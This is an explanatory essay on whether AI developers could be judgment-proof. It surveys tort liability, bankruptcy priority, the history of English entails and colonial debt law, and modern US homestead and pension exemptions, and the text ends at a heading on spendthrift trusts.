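# Judgment-proof AI developers: could creditor shields and asset partitioning leave victims unpaid?

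## What makes a defendant judgment-proof?

A defendant is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court has awarded, or when the law gives the plaintiff no way to take the defendant's assets. Lawyers use the term for uninsured drivers, failed manufacturers and people whose only wealth is a house that creditors cannot legally seize. *The Death of Liability* (LoPucki, 1996) defines a judgment-proof debtor as one that either has no wealth or holds it in forms that legal process cannot reach.

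The term "judgment-proof" has entered the debate over artificial intelligence because American courts are now hearing the first tort suits against AI developers over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligent injury, for which the victim can claim damages. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* among these suits. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes "AI's judgment-proof problem," in which a bad enough catastrophe would cost more than the firm responsible could pay, and the victims would bear the rest.

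Being judgment-proof is a matter of degree. *The Judgment-Proof Society* (Gilles 2006) gives the example of a person with $20,000 in assets, who is not judgment-proof against a $10,000 claim but is 80 percent judgment-proof against a $100,000 claim and 98 percent against a $1 million claim. How judgment-proof an AI developer is therefore depends on the size of the claim.

### Not liable, or liable and unable to pay

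Suppose a small company sells pharmacies an AI agent that fills repeat prescriptions. The agent gets two doses wrong, and two patients who have never heard of the company end up in hospital, one with losses of $150,000 and the other with $50,000.

The patients may get nothing because the company owes them nothing. Most tort claims rest on negligence, so the patients would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes courts as hesitant to extend it to new activities. Products liability, which is partly strict, may not help either. The few courts that had considered whether software is a "product" had mostly decided that it was not, unless it came inside a physical object.

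The patients must also prove causation, which can be hard with AI. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even where the facts are clear, a court may treat a stranger's misuse of the model as an intervening cause that frees the developer from liability, unless the developer could have foreseen it. Some harms are poorly suited to lawsuits. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of AI-made misinformation in an election, and adds that many governments are immune from suit by default.

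Now suppose the patients win. The court finds the company negligent and awards them $200,000, but they cannot collect. Only this case is the judgment-proof problem, and changing liability rules does little to solve it. If a legislature replaced negligence with strict liability, more patients would win, but a company with empty accounts would pay them no more than before. Conversely, Friedman wants other AI firms to cover what a bankrupt one cannot pay, but he concedes that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found any firm liable.

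The two failures can be hard to tell apart from outside, because lawyers consider whether they can collect before they bring a case. Gilles quotes a tort lawyer who learned on the first day of practice that a case needs liability, damages and collectibility, and who looks for collectibility first. American plaintiffs' lawyers typically work for a third of what the client recovers, so by Gilles's rule of thumb, a claim is worth bringing only if the amount at stake is at least three times the lawyer's expected costs. If the defendant has no insurance and no reachable assets, lawyers usually decline the case, and no court decides whether the defendant was liable. Finding few unpaid judgments against AI developers would therefore be poor evidence that victims are being paid.

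### From judgment to money

Suppose the patients do find a lawyer. Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, and a case that goes to judgment can take years. If the patients win, the court declares that the defendant owes them a debt. As Gilles explains, the court does not order the defendant to pay it, so the patients have to collect it themselves.

A creditor usually enforces a judgment through a writ of execution, a court's instruction to an officer to satisfy the judgment out of the debtor's property. Under the standard federal procedure in the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 69. Execution*, the writ follows the law of the state where the property is, and the creditor may demand information about the debtor's assets from the debtor or anyone else. According to the U.S. Marshals Service, a marshal then seizes the property, keeps it under the court's supervision, advertises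 it and sells it. The creditor may have to advance the marshal's expenses.

A writ of execution normally applies within only one state. Other American states must honor the judgment once the creditor proves it there, but a foreign country may require the victim to litigate the whole claim again. This matters if the developer is abroad and keeps nothing of value where the injury happened. Execution also applies only to property, so the sheriff will sell a debtor's car but will not jail the debtor for being unable to pay.

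Tort claimants also tend to reach a defendant's assets late. A creditor with a contract claim can often have a court freeze the debtor's assets while the suit is pending, but most tort claimants either cannot or must first prove that the defendant is hiding property. Gilles estimates that a defendant typically has several years after a suit begins to rearrange its affairs. Courts can reverse a fraudulent transfer, though LoPucki thinks the procedure is so burdensome that reversals are relatively rare. Some transfers are also lawful, such as paying a favored creditor in full the day before the sheriff comes to seize the debtor's property.

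If the company cannot pay everyone, it can file for bankruptcy. The filing triggers an automatic stay, which immediately halts lawsuits and collection against the debtor. In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee sells what the debtor has and divides the proceeds among creditors. Chapter 11, according to U.S. Courts' *Process*, is for businesses that want to keep operating. The company repays part of its debts under a court-approved plan and receives a discharge, which releases it from the rest.

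An individual can also get a discharge in Chapter 7, though not from a debt for willful and malicious injury. A company cannot, but this does almost nothing to help the patients. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of California's *Pro Se Creditor's Handbook* explains that the company still owes the money but has no assets left, and that in many cases it dissolves with its debts unpaid. The handbook warns that most unsecured creditors receive little or nothing. In 94 to 95 percent of that court's cases, the trustee finds nothing to distribute. Households file most American bankruptcies, so the figure doesn't predict what creditors would recover from a well-funded AI laboratory, but it does show that empty estates are common.

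### Three ways of going unpaid

A victim can win a valid judgment and still collect nothing because the law exempts the debtor's property. For instance, a programmer in Texas who loses a lawsuit can keep a house worth millions, because state law bars creditors from seizing the family home. Gilles calls such people judgment-proof "in law", as opposed to "in fact", and argues that they far outnumber those who are simply poor. Exemptions mainly protect individuals, since a corporation has no homestead or wages. They therefore matter much more when a victim sues a lone developer, or a founder personally, than when the victim sues a company.

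A defendant may also be judgment-proof because another legal person owns the property. For example, a subsidiary that sells an AI agent may owe the damages while its parent owns the cash and the data centers. LoPucki states the ordinary rule that a judgment against one corporation does not reach its parent, subsidiary, sister company or shareholders. The same holds within a family, so a judgment against a member who owns nothing does not reach a relative's fortune.

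A defendant can also be judgment-proof because it owns too little. Suppose a startup with $1 million in the bank causes $50 million of harm. It has not hidden or sheltered anything, so changing the rules on exemptions would not produce the missing $49 million. That money has to come from outside the firm, for example from an insurer.

Borrowing complicates this last case. A secured creditor is a lender with a claim on a particular asset and is paid from that asset before anyone else. Such claims are closer to a shortage of assets, since the company normally received cash for the pledge and has since spent it, though Gilles regards them as in effect another exemption. But a company can create the shortage on purpose. LoPucki describes firms that borrow more than their assets would fetch in a forced sale. If a victim pushed for a sale, the proceeds would go to the secured lender, so creditors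 who understand this often write off what they are owed, and the firm keeps trading.

### Lenders and victims

A bank that lends to the pharmacy-software company chooses to become its creditor. Before lending, it reads the accounts, sets an interest rate to match the risk and asks for security. If the company is small, the bank will routinely ask the owners for personal guarantees too. LoPucki points out that the shareholders of a small company therefore have limited liability to the people it injures, losing at most what they invested, but unlimited liability to its bank.

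The patients are involuntary creditors. They did not know they would have a claim until the drug reached them, so they could not check the company's finances, charge it for the risk or demand collateral. In *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026) count tort victims among the clearest examples of "non-adjusting" creditors, who cannot change their terms as the debtor gets riskier. Someone who signs up for a chatbot could in theory shop around for a solvent provider. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez doubt that this happens much, because torts are hard to predict and often harm people who have no dealings with the firm.

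Timing also hurts the patients. When several creditors have claims on the same asset, the earliest claim is usually paid first, and the bank registered its claim when it made the loan. The patients can obtain a lien, a legal claim on specific property, only after judgment. If the company then files for bankruptcy within 90 days, the patients lose the lien and are unsecured again.

Most countries, including the United States, treat tort claims as ordinary unsecured debts in insolvency, though Spain gives them priority. American damages awards are far larger than those elsewhere. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez liken this to a boost in priority, because a bigger claim draws a bigger share when unsecured creditors divide what remains, but that is only what is left after the secured lender is paid.

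### The order of payment

In a liquidation, the secured creditor first takes the value of its collateral, up to the amount of its loan. The U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate* sets the order of payment for the rest. Priority claims come first, including the costs of the bankruptcy itself, some taxes and some unpaid wages. General unsecured creditors, including tort victims and unpaid suppliers, come next, and each receives the same fraction of their claim. Late claims rank below these, followed by punitive damages, and the debtor keeps any surplus.

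Suppose the pharmacy-software company has $100,000 in assets, all pledged to a bank for an $80,000 loan. The two patients hold judgments of $150,000 and $50,000, and there are no other debts. The bank takes its $80,000, which leaves $20,000 for the patients, or ten cents on the dollar. The first patient receives $15,000 and the second receives $5,000. In reality, the trustee's fees would come out first and reduce both sums.

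It helps to run the same company through other rules:

| Ranking of the bank's $80,000 loan | Bank receives | Patients receive | Share of the patients' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured, ahead of the patients | $80,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| Unsecured, level with the patients | $28,600 | $71,400 | 36% |
| Behind the patients | $0 | $100,000 | 50% |

These patients recover a good deal less because the bank is paid first. But even if the law put them ahead of every other creditor, half their losses would go unpaid, because the company has only $100,000.

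Scholars have argued over this ranking for decades. In the 1990s the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried criticized it, arguing that a firm and its bank can pledge assets to enlarge their own shares at the expense of creditors who cannot respond. Defenders answer that lenders without priority would charge more or stop lending, and that new loans keep firms in business, which benefits their other creditors. LoPucki, who would himself put involuntary creditors first, describes another defense, that the debtor would not own the asset without the lender's money. That argument is persuasive for a mortgage on a building, but much less so for a software company that pledged everything it had and spent the loan on salaries and computing time.

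Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would keep secured lenders first in line for repayment by default, but give tort victims higher priority where insurance does not already protect them. They admit that nobody has clear evidence on whether the gains would exceed the higher cost of credit.

### Kinds of AI developer

How much any of this matters depends on who built the system. A lone programmer who publishes a model is a natural person and can use property exemptions and a bankruptcy discharge. A small company like the one above probably has few assets and may have pledged them all. A subsidiary may have just as little for victims to collect, even if its parent is rich.

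By contrast, independent frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and technology giants, such as Google and Meta, could pay an award of $200,000 without defaulting. The concern with these companies is that they could cause more harm than they could pay for. For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. He doubts that any single AI firm could cover losses that large.

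A single product can involve several of these developers. The pharmacy company may well have built its agent on a frontier laboratory's model, running on a tech giant's computers. If so, the patients' best hope of payment is to show that one of the richer firms was also at fault, which means proving negligence and causation against a defendant with far better lawyers.

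## How did entails and the common law keep land from creditors?

Until the nineteenth century, an English landowner could have large debts and thousands of acres and still be close to judgment-proof. His creditors could take his furniture and cattle and have him imprisoned, but no ordinary creditor could make a court sell his land. The common law gave him most of this protection by default. Families who wanted more used entails and settlements, which could leave the man living on an estate with little more than the right to enjoy it for life.

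### What an English creditor could take

*Tessier v. Wyse*, a Maryland judgment, explains why the old English rules exempted land from creditors' claims. Under feudalism a landholder owed services to the king and could not sell his land. A forced sale would have disrupted public revenue, and a lender could hardly claim to have relied on property that the borrower was unable to sell. Lawyers also argued that creditors who took a farmer's fields would stop him from tilling them. The feudal reasons lapsed once owners could sell freely, but the exemption continued.

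*Creating an American Property Law* (Priest 2006), a history of creditors' claims on land, describes the four writs available from the late thirteenth century to an unsecured creditor with a judgment. One told the sheriff to seize and sell the debtor's goods. Another did the same and also gave the creditor a claim on the future income from the debtor's land. A third sent the debtor to prison, but the creditor could not collect from the land while he was there. Some debtors therefore had a friendly creditor jail them so that their families could stay on the estate.

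The writ of elegit, which Parliament created in 1285, came closest to reaching the land. The creditor first took the debtor's goods at an appraised value, leaving him his oxen and plough animals. If the goods did not cover the debt, the creditor took possession of half the land until its income had paid off the rest. The creditor could farm or let the land but not sell it, and the debtor could sue him for damaging it.

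On Priest's account, all of these remedies ended when the debtor died. His executors paid his debts out of his personal property, but his land went directly to his heir, normally the eldest son. Unsecured creditors had no claim against the heir, so they lost whatever the personal property did not cover unless the debtor had ordered a sale of the land in his will or the heir chose to pay as a matter of honor. Samuel Romilly, who tried to change the law in 1816, complained that a landowner could "live in splendour on his property" while his creditors faced ruin.

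Landowners sometimes sold land to pay their debts, because the sheriff could seize their bedding and livestock, and lenders eventually refused to lend more against an estate deep in debt. But the owner decided when to sell and at what price.

### Mortgages and the Court of Chancery

A lender who wanted a claim on the land had to bargain for one. The owner could mortgage his estate or seal a bond that expressly bound his heirs. Under such a bond, the heir might have to pay the debt out of the land he inherited.

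Even a mortgage was slow to enforce. In the early seventeenth century the Court of Chancery, which applied equity rather than common law, decided that a borrower who missed his deadline could still redeem the land within a reasonable time, whatever the contract said. The lender therefore needed a judgment from a common-law court and then a foreclosure decree from Chancery, which was notorious for expense and delay. He also had to deal with any relatives who had earlier claims under a family settlement, and the heir could contest the case.

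Chancery judges tended to favor the family. Priest reports that they sometimes read a will as entailing land on the future children of an estranged, childless couple in their fifties, so the land could not be sold to pay debts. When a landowner died owing money on a mortgage, Chancery paid the lender from the personal property first and sold the mortgaged land only if that ran out. The heir kept his land at the expense of his younger siblings, who would otherwise have shared the personal property. Parliament ended this mortgage rule in 1854.

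### How the entail worked

An owner in fee simple, the fullest form of ownership, could sell his land or leave it to anyone. An entail, or fee tail, took that freedom away from his successors. The owner granted the land to his son "and the heirs of his body," meaning the son's direct descendants. At first, judges let the son sell the land once he had a child. The clause *De Donis Conditionalibus*, part of the same statute of 1285 that created elegit, required them to enforce the grant as written. The land then had to pass to the son's heir, and to that heir's heir, whatever the son had tried to do with it. Each holder had full use of the land but could not bind it beyond his own death.

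Lawyers found a way around this with the common recovery, a staged lawsuit. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The holder conveyed the land to an accomplice.
2. The intended buyer sued the accomplice, pretending to have a better title.
3. The defense called on a third man who had supposedly guaranteed the title, and who then failed to defend it.
4. The court awarded the land to the buyer in fee simple and left the heirs with a claim against the third man for land of equal value.

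The third man was usually a petty official who took a fee for the job and owned no land. The trick worked because the heirs' only claim was against someone judgment-proof. *The End of Entail* (2015), a later article by Priest, quotes the legal historian J.H. Baker as saying that holders could freely turn an entail into a fee simple by the end of the fifteenth century.

A debtor could break the entail and sell the land if he wanted to pay his creditors, but they could not break it if he refused. This was convenient for him, but it left a serious gap for a family worried about a spendthrift son, since he could break the entail and sell too.

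The strict settlement closed most of that gap. When the heir to an estate married, the family gave him only a life interest and gave the entail to his unborn eldest son. Trustees protected the unborn child's share. The settlement also charged the land with an income for the wife if she outlived her husband and with lump sums or annuities for the younger children. A life tenant could not carry out a common recovery alone. His son could join him in one after coming of age, but families usually resettled the land at that point, making the son a life tenant and passing the entail to his own unborn heir. Baker thinks this kept much of England in the same families until Victorian times and beyond. A life tenant who needed to sell could ask Parliament for a private act.

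The common law exempted land held in fee simple from creditors' claims. Under a settlement, however, most of the land's value belonged to people other than the debtor, including some not yet born, so repealing the exemption would have given creditors only the debtor's life interest.

### An indebted landowner

Suppose a landowner holds an entailed estate that brings in £400 a year and would sell for £8,000. He owes £5,000 on a judgment, and his goods are worth £1,000. The creditor obtains a writ of elegit and takes the goods and half the land, which yields £200 a year. Ignoring interest, the creditor needs twenty years to collect the remaining £4,000.

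The landowner dies after six years. The creditor has received £1,000 in goods and £1,200 in income, and he must now give up the land. The son owes him nothing, because the son takes the estate under the original grant, not as a gift from his father. The creditor can still claim against the executors, but he has already taken the goods. He has lost £2,800, although the estate was worth more than the debt throughout.

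According to Priest, the creditor on an ordinary debt would have done no better without an entail, since the heir to a fee simple also took the land free of such debts. The entail mattered more against careful lenders who took a bond that bound the borrower's heirs, because such a bond could reach a fee simple after the owner's death but not entailed land.

### The Debt Recovery Act

The American colonies began with English law, and people who lent money there complained about it. In 1720 Robert Carter, a leading Virginia planter, wrote that a Mr. Lee had bought land as his affairs were failing and then died, leaving his family with the land while his creditors bore the loss. Some colonies changed the rule to attract credit. From 1675, Massachusetts let creditors take land for unsecured debts. Colonies that grew staple crops with slave labor mostly kept the English protection, though Barbados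 did not. Priest suggests that these colonies could keep it and still get credit because merchants would lend against the crop.

When sugar and tobacco prices fell in the late 1720s, many planters stopped paying their debts. In 1731 London merchants petitioned the Crown, complaining that colonial laws left them without a remedy, and Parliament responded with the Debt Recovery Act of 1732. From September 29 of that year, houses, land and enslaved people in Britain's American and West Indian colonies were liable for every kind of debt. Courts had to sell them by the procedures they already used for personal property, which in most colonies meant an auction. An heir now received only what the creditors had left. Land in England remained exempt for another century.

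The merchants worried mainly about the credit they had given planters to buy slaves. Virginia imported 184 enslaved people in 1731, 1,291 in 1732 and 3,222 in 1736. Priest calls these figures suggestive but not conclusive, and caution is warranted because the act applied only to the last three months of 1732 and Virginia had already made slaves liable for debts in 1705. The act made Virginia's land liable too, and it stopped colonial assemblies from ever shielding slaves from creditors. Priest's book *Credit Nation* describes how people whom planters pledged as collateral could be auctioned and separated from their families after a bad harvest or because of a careless owner. In 1797 Parliament repealed the act as it applied to slaves in Britain's remaining colonies, but American creditors could seize and sell people until emancipation.

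Some evidence suggests that the act made credit cheaper. In 1739, Jamaica cut its maximum legal interest rate from 10 to 8 percent, citing creditors' greater security as the reason. But lenders did not always obey such limits, and so many other things affected colonial trade that Priest does not try to estimate the size of the act's effect.

### Entailed land as the last refuge

The act made courts sell whatever the debtor owned, but it left the entail in place. A holder in tail owned only an interest for his own lifetime, so that was all the courts could sell. The table applies the different rules to the landowner above, who dies six years after the judgment.

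| Rule | What the creditor gets from the land | Total received on the £5,000 debt |
|---|---|---|
| English law, fee simple, ordinary debt | Half the income for six years | £2,200 |
| English law, fee simple, bond that binds the heirs | Half the income for six years, then the rest from the heir's land | £5,000 |
| English law, entail, either kind of debt | Half the income for six years | £2,200 |
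| Debt Recovery Act, fee simple | The proceeds of selling the land | £5,000 |
| Debt Recovery Act, entail | The price of a life interest | £1,000 plus that price |

Before 1732, an entail gave a colonial landowner little extra protection against ordinary debts, but afterward it was the main protection he had left. *Credit Nation* argues that Virginians used entails to protect their land from creditors, while the older view among historians is that they were imitating the English aristocracy.

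Virginia made entails unusually hard to break. A statute of 1705 banned the common recovery, so a holder needed an act of the colonial legislature to break an entail. Virginians could entail slaves as well as land, but from 1727 creditors could seize entailed slaves for the holder's debts. In 1748 a committee of legislators noticed that holders could use this rule to get around an entail. A holder could borrow money, admit the debt in court and let the lender take the slaves, and his heirs would lose them.

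Historians disagree about how much land Virginians entailed. C. Ray Keim studied wills and found that few created entails. Holly Brewer objects that entailed land stayed entailed without any new will, and estimates that entails covered between half and three quarters of Virginia's privately owned land. Priest thinks nobody can settle the question without matching wills to particular parcels.

Priest wrote in 2006 that every state had abolished the entail by 1800, but the statutes she cites in *The End of Entail* show a more uneven process. Virginia abolished it in 1776 on Thomas Jefferson's proposal, followed by Georgia in 1777, New York in 1782, North Carolina in 1784 and Kentucky in 1796. Massachusetts and Pennsylvania instead let holders break an entail with a simple deed, and Pennsylvania allowed new entails until 1855.

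### Family security or cheaper credit?

After independence, most states kept Parliament's rule that creditors could seize land. Supporters, whom Priest calls commercial republicans, thought that a country without an aristocracy should expose land to the same risks as any other wealth. The congressman James Bayard called the exemption of land a remnant of feudalism and warned that merchants would not lend to a man who could put the money into land and keep it. A Virginian who signed himself "A True Friend" argued in 1787 that his state had excellent land to offer as security, but lenders went elsewhere because they could not seize it.

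The other side also claimed to be defending the republic. Most states let only landowners vote, so a farmer who lost his land to a creditor could lose his vote with it. John Haywood, a North Carolina lawyer, argued in 1794 that a state grew stronger as it gained freeholders, and that the law should therefore protect their land from creditors as far as justice allowed. Albert Gallatin, a leading Republican in Congress, made the practical point that forced sales often brought much less than the land was worth.

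Jefferson's views partly supported each side. He abolished the entail in Virginia because it sustained an aristocracy, yet he told James Madison in 1789 that no man had a natural right to burden his land with debts that would outlive him. Landon Carter, who opposed Jefferson's bill, thought it would rob the next generation of its estates and leave it with the debts.

In 1748 Virginia went back to the English rules for debts between its own residents, and it kept them until 1849. Under a compromise Pennsylvania had adopted in 1705, a creditor could force a sale only if seven years' income from the land would not pay the debt. This rule addresses Gallatin's worry fairly well, because a farmer with a modest debt lost some income but kept his farm. However, the lender might wait seven years for his money.

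More recent evidence partly supports both sides. Priest cites a study by Jeremy Berkowitz and Michelle White, who found that lenders charged small unincorporated firms more for credit, and refused them more often, in states with unlimited exemptions for the family home. But Wei Fan and White found that people in states with generous exemptions were more likely to own such a business, perhaps because they had less to lose if it failed.

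### Did the injured figure at all?

Nearly everyone in this argument was thinking about lenders, who could insist on a mortgage or make a landowner break his entail before they lent. Someone run down by the landowner's coach was an involuntary creditor and had no chance to do either.

English law gave some creditors better access to land, but only if the debtor had agreed to it by signing a mortgage or sealing a bond. If the debtor had formally acknowledged the debt before a merchant or staple court, the creditor could take possession of all his land instead of half. Reviewing this history in *Riggs v. Sterling* (1886), the Michigan Supreme Court stressed that a debtor lost the use of all his land only where he had consented. A tort victim had only the ordinary writs. If the £5,000 in the example had been damages for an injury, the victim would have collected the same £2,200.

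Victims could also do worse than lenders. Under an old common-law rule, many personal claims, such as a claim for battery, ended when the wrongdoer died. If a landowner died before the case was over, a lender could still sue the executors for the debt, but a victim with such a claim could not recover even from the landowner's movable property, such as furniture.

The history shows clearly how a rich defendant could keep his land from a creditor with a judgment, but it contains very little evidence of how many injured people went unpaid as a result. *Credit Nation* reports that debt cases dominated the dockets of colonial county courts, and the disputes in Priest's history are between merchants, planters and heirs. The Debt Recovery Act covered "Demands" of every kind, which seems broad enough to include a judgment for damages, but the merchants who asked for the Act wanted to collect on loans.

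### England changes its mind

England removed its own protections for land slowly. In 1807 Parliament made the land of "traders," a legal category for people in commerce, liable for their unsecured debts both during life and after death. Other landowners kept the exemption. Priest dates its general repeal to 1833, whereas the Michigan Supreme Court held that creditors could not have a debtor's land sold until an act of 1838. The 1833 act made land left at death available for ordinary debts, while the 1838 act strengthened creditors' claims on the land of living debtors.

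Neither reform let a life tenant's creditors take the family's share of a settled estate. The Settled Land Acts later allowed the life tenant to sell the land, but the money went to the trustees and stayed in the settlement. In 1925 Parliament abolished primogeniture, the rule that gave all of a landowner's land to his eldest son if he left no will. From the 1840s, by contrast, most American states passed laws that protected the family home from creditors.

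## What can homestead exemptions and protective trusts keep from tort victims today?

Depending on the state, Americans who lose a lawsuit may be able to keep the full value of a house, most of each paycheck, a pension, and money that a relative left in trust. The homestead exemption, which protects the house, is the closest of these to the old English rule that kept land from creditors, but most states copied it from Texas.

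### How the exemption spread

In the 1820s Mexico began offering settlers free land that their creditors in the United States could not take. Texas, then under Mexican rule, adopted a similar law in 1829 and passed its own exemption in 1839, after independence. *There's No Place Like Home* (Morantz, 2006) dates the first imitators to 1841, when Georgia and Mississippi passed homestead laws. Alabama followed in 1843 and Florida in 1845. By 1864, thirty-one states and territories had such laws.

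Southern legislators hurried to pass homestead exemptions because the Panic of 1837 had ruined many families, and some were leaving for Texas to start again. Elsewhere, labor reformers and many abolitionists supported the exemption, as did temperance campaigners, who accused creditors of encouraging husbands to drink. After emancipation, many southern states used it to keep freed people from acquiring land.

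Opponents complained that homestead exemptions would encourage fraud, make credit scarce and give wives too much say over their husbands' business. In 1849, a critic who signed himself "T." objected in an abolitionist paper that the exemption would rob the unpaid laborer, who owned nothing, to benefit someone who already had a house. Other readers replied that it would break up large estates and help poor workers rise. T.'s objection applies even more strongly to tort victims, who, unlike the laborer, never agreed to deal with the debtor.

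Most of the homestead laws protected the home of a "head of family" without defining the term. State high courts heard roughly 4,000 appeals over them before 1900. Morantz finds that judges were generous to men who supported dependents. They usually let a widower keep the exemption even if he had nobody left to support, but a woman who left her husband often lost hers.

Nearly every state also required both spouses to consent before anyone could sell or mortgage the homestead. Ezra McCallister, a Californian, took advantage of this by mortgaging his land with a woman who posed as his wife. When the bank tried to foreclose, he revealed that his real wife was legally insane and had never signed. The California Supreme Court sided with the real wife in 1895. The bank could still sue for its money, but it lost its claim on the land.

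### How much of a house is exempt?

Texas puts no limit on the value of an exempt home, and Nolo's *The Texas Homestead Exemption* says the unlimited exemption also covers a burial plot. But a family can keep no more than ten acres in a town or 200 in the country. Florida also has no limit on value, but it protects only half an acre inside a municipality and 160 acres outside one. Massachusetts protects $125,000 automatically and up to $1 million if the owner files a declaration.

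Texas judges tend to resolve doubts about the homestead exemption in the owner's favor. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas has explained that courts read the homestead provisions liberally because the provisions keep people from losing their homes.

States have always differed widely on the size of the homestead exemption. In 1996, according to figures Gilles cites, seven states had no dollar limit, nine exempted more than $100,000, and five had no exemption. Many states have since raised their limits.

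Where a state caps its homestead exemption, a creditor can force a sale of the home to reach the equity above the cap, but forced sales usually bring less than market value. Gilles gives the example of a defendant who owes $100,000 and has a $200,000 house with a $90,000 mortgage, in a state that exempts $50,000. If the house sold at market value, the victim would collect $60,000. If it sells for $160,000, the mortgage lender takes $90,000, the defendant keeps $50,000 and the victim gets $20,000.

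The defendant can also keep the $60,000 from the victim by borrowing against the house before the trial and using the loan to pay off credit cards. The new lender will then rank ahead of the victim.

### Do exemptions bind tort victims?

Homestead exemptions almost always apply to tort claims, though this was once in doubt. Many nineteenth-century statutes exempted property from "debts contracted" by the owner. A pedestrian whom the owner ran over had made no contract with him, and so could reasonably argue that the exemption did not apply. Gilles reports that courts split on the question.

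The overwhelming majority of exemption laws now protect a debtor's property from tort claims, even when the tort was intentional, and many did so from the beginning. Tennessee's constitution of 1870 protected the homestead from "sale under legal process", which on its face includes a sale to satisfy a tort judgment. In Indiana, the courts applied the state's exemptions against contract creditors but not against tort victims in *Smith v. Wood* (1882). This remained the law until 1986, when the legislature amended the statute to cover tort claims too.

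There are good reasons for Indiana's old rule, since a victim, unlike a lender, cannot allow for the exemption in advance and may lose their own home to medical bills. The best argument against it is that if the exemption exists to keep the debtor's spouse and children housed, they need it just as much when the debt comes from a car crash as when it comes from a bank loan. But that argument supports protecting an adequate house, and probably not a mansion.

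In *Havoco v. Hill* (2001), the Florida Supreme Court held that the state constitution protected a debtor's house from his creditors even if he had bought it specifically to defraud them. Hill, a longtime Tennessee resident, paid $650,000 in cash for a house in Destin, Florida, two days before a $15 million tort judgment won by Havoco, a company, became enforceable against him.

Less dramatic versions of this are common, because most courts let a debtor convert ordinary property into exempt property unless there is further evidence of fraud. Gilles describes an Arizona couple, the Craters, who sold $40,000 of stock after being sued and used the money to pay down a second mortgage. Their exempt equity rose from $25,000 to $65,000, and the bankruptcy court allowed it. According to training slides for lawyers from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, however, whether a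 debtor can do this depends on the asset, its value, the reason and the timing.

### What bankruptcy changes

A debtor who files for bankruptcy can generally still use state exemptions, but in 2005 Congress added some limits, partly to stop people from moving to Florida or Texas just before filing.

Section 522(p) of the Bankruptcy Code caps the homestead exemption for any interest in a home that the debtor acquired within 1,215 days (about three years and four months) before filing. Congress originally set the cap at $125,000. It rises with inflation and has been $214,000 since April 2025. Someone who did today what Hill did and filed for bankruptcy a year later would lose most of the house's value.

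The cap applies only in bankruptcy, though, and Gilles points out that a defendant can often wait out the 1,215 days while the suit is pending. A defendant who moves to Texas when he first faces a claim may therefore have a fully exempt house by the time he files for bankruptcy.

Section 522(q) applies the same dollar cap however long the debtor has owned the home, but only for certain kinds of wrongdoing. The provision that matters most to injured people covers debts from a crime, an intentional tort, or willful or reckless misconduct that caused serious physical injury or death in the previous five years. Other parts cover some felonies, securities violations and fraud by fiduciaries. Debtors can still keep more than the cap if they or their dependents reasonably need it for support. The cap can apply to Texas homesteads. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Texas upheld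 a trustee's and a creditor's section 522(q) objections to a debtor's homestead claim in *In re Bounds* (2013).

Under section 523(a)(6), a debt for willful and malicious injury survives bankruptcy, but the section does not let the victim take exempt property. In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), a medical malpractice case, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the debtor must have intended the injury itself. Recklessness is not enough, although Congress has separately barred the discharge of debts for injuries from drunk driving.

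The two sections therefore set different thresholds. The table shows how each applies to someone who files under Chapter 7 after owning an expensive Texas house for years.

| What the debtor did | Protection for the house | The unpaid debt afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessly caused serious physical injury | Full value | Discharged |
| Recklessly caused serious physical injury | $214,000, or more if needed for support | Discharged, unless another exception applies |
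| Intended and caused serious physical injury | $214,000, or more if needed for support | Survives |
| Intended to harm someone by defamation, with no physical injury | Full value, unless another part of section 522(q) applies | Survives |

A victim of ordinary carelessness gets no help from either section. The 2005 law introduced a means test that pushes people with above-median incomes out of Chapter 7 and into a repayment plan, but the test applies only to people whose debts are mainly consumer debts. The few courts to consider the question have held that a tort judgment is not a consumer debt. As Gilles complains, Congress gave credit card companies a protection that it did not give to tort victims.

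### Wages, pensions and property owned with a spouse

Garnishment requires an employer to pay part of a worker's wages to a creditor, and federal law generally limits it to 25 percent of take-home pay. States can protect more, and Texas forbids garnishment by ordinary creditors. Gilles estimated that garnishing the average private-sector wage in 2003 would bring in at most about $125 a week. If the tort was unintentional, the worker could stop these payments by getting a bankruptcy discharge.

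Retirement savings are harder for creditors to reach than wages and worth far more in total. Americans held about $10 trillion in retirement plans in 2002, more than their home equity. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) prevents most creditors from taking a pension while it is in the plan. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Guidry* (1990) that this stops some victims from getting relief, but it thought Congress had chosen to protect pensioners and their dependents, who are often blameless.

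O.J. Simpson's case shows how much a pension can protect. In 1997 a civil jury found that he had killed Nicole Brown Simpson and Ron Goldman, and the families won $33.5 million. Simpson had $4.1 million in exempt pension funds. By Gilles's account, the funds began paying him about $300,000 a year in 2002, and because he lived in Florida, the families could not take those payments either.

ERISA does not cover individual retirement accounts, but most states exempt them. Since 2005 a federal exemption has also protected them in bankruptcy, up to a limit that is now about $1.7 million.

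In at least fifteen states, married couples can also protect property by owning it as tenants by the entirety, because only a creditor of both spouses can force a sale. If a surgeon injures a patient, the patient has a claim against the surgeon but not the surgeon's husband, so the patient can't collect from the couple's house until they sell it or divorce. This protection can work like an unlimited homestead exemption, and it can also cover investment property. Some states with tiny homestead exemptions are therefore less favorable to creditors than they look. Of the five states that had no homestead exemption in 1996, four had a strong form of this joint ownership.

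### Spendthrift trusts

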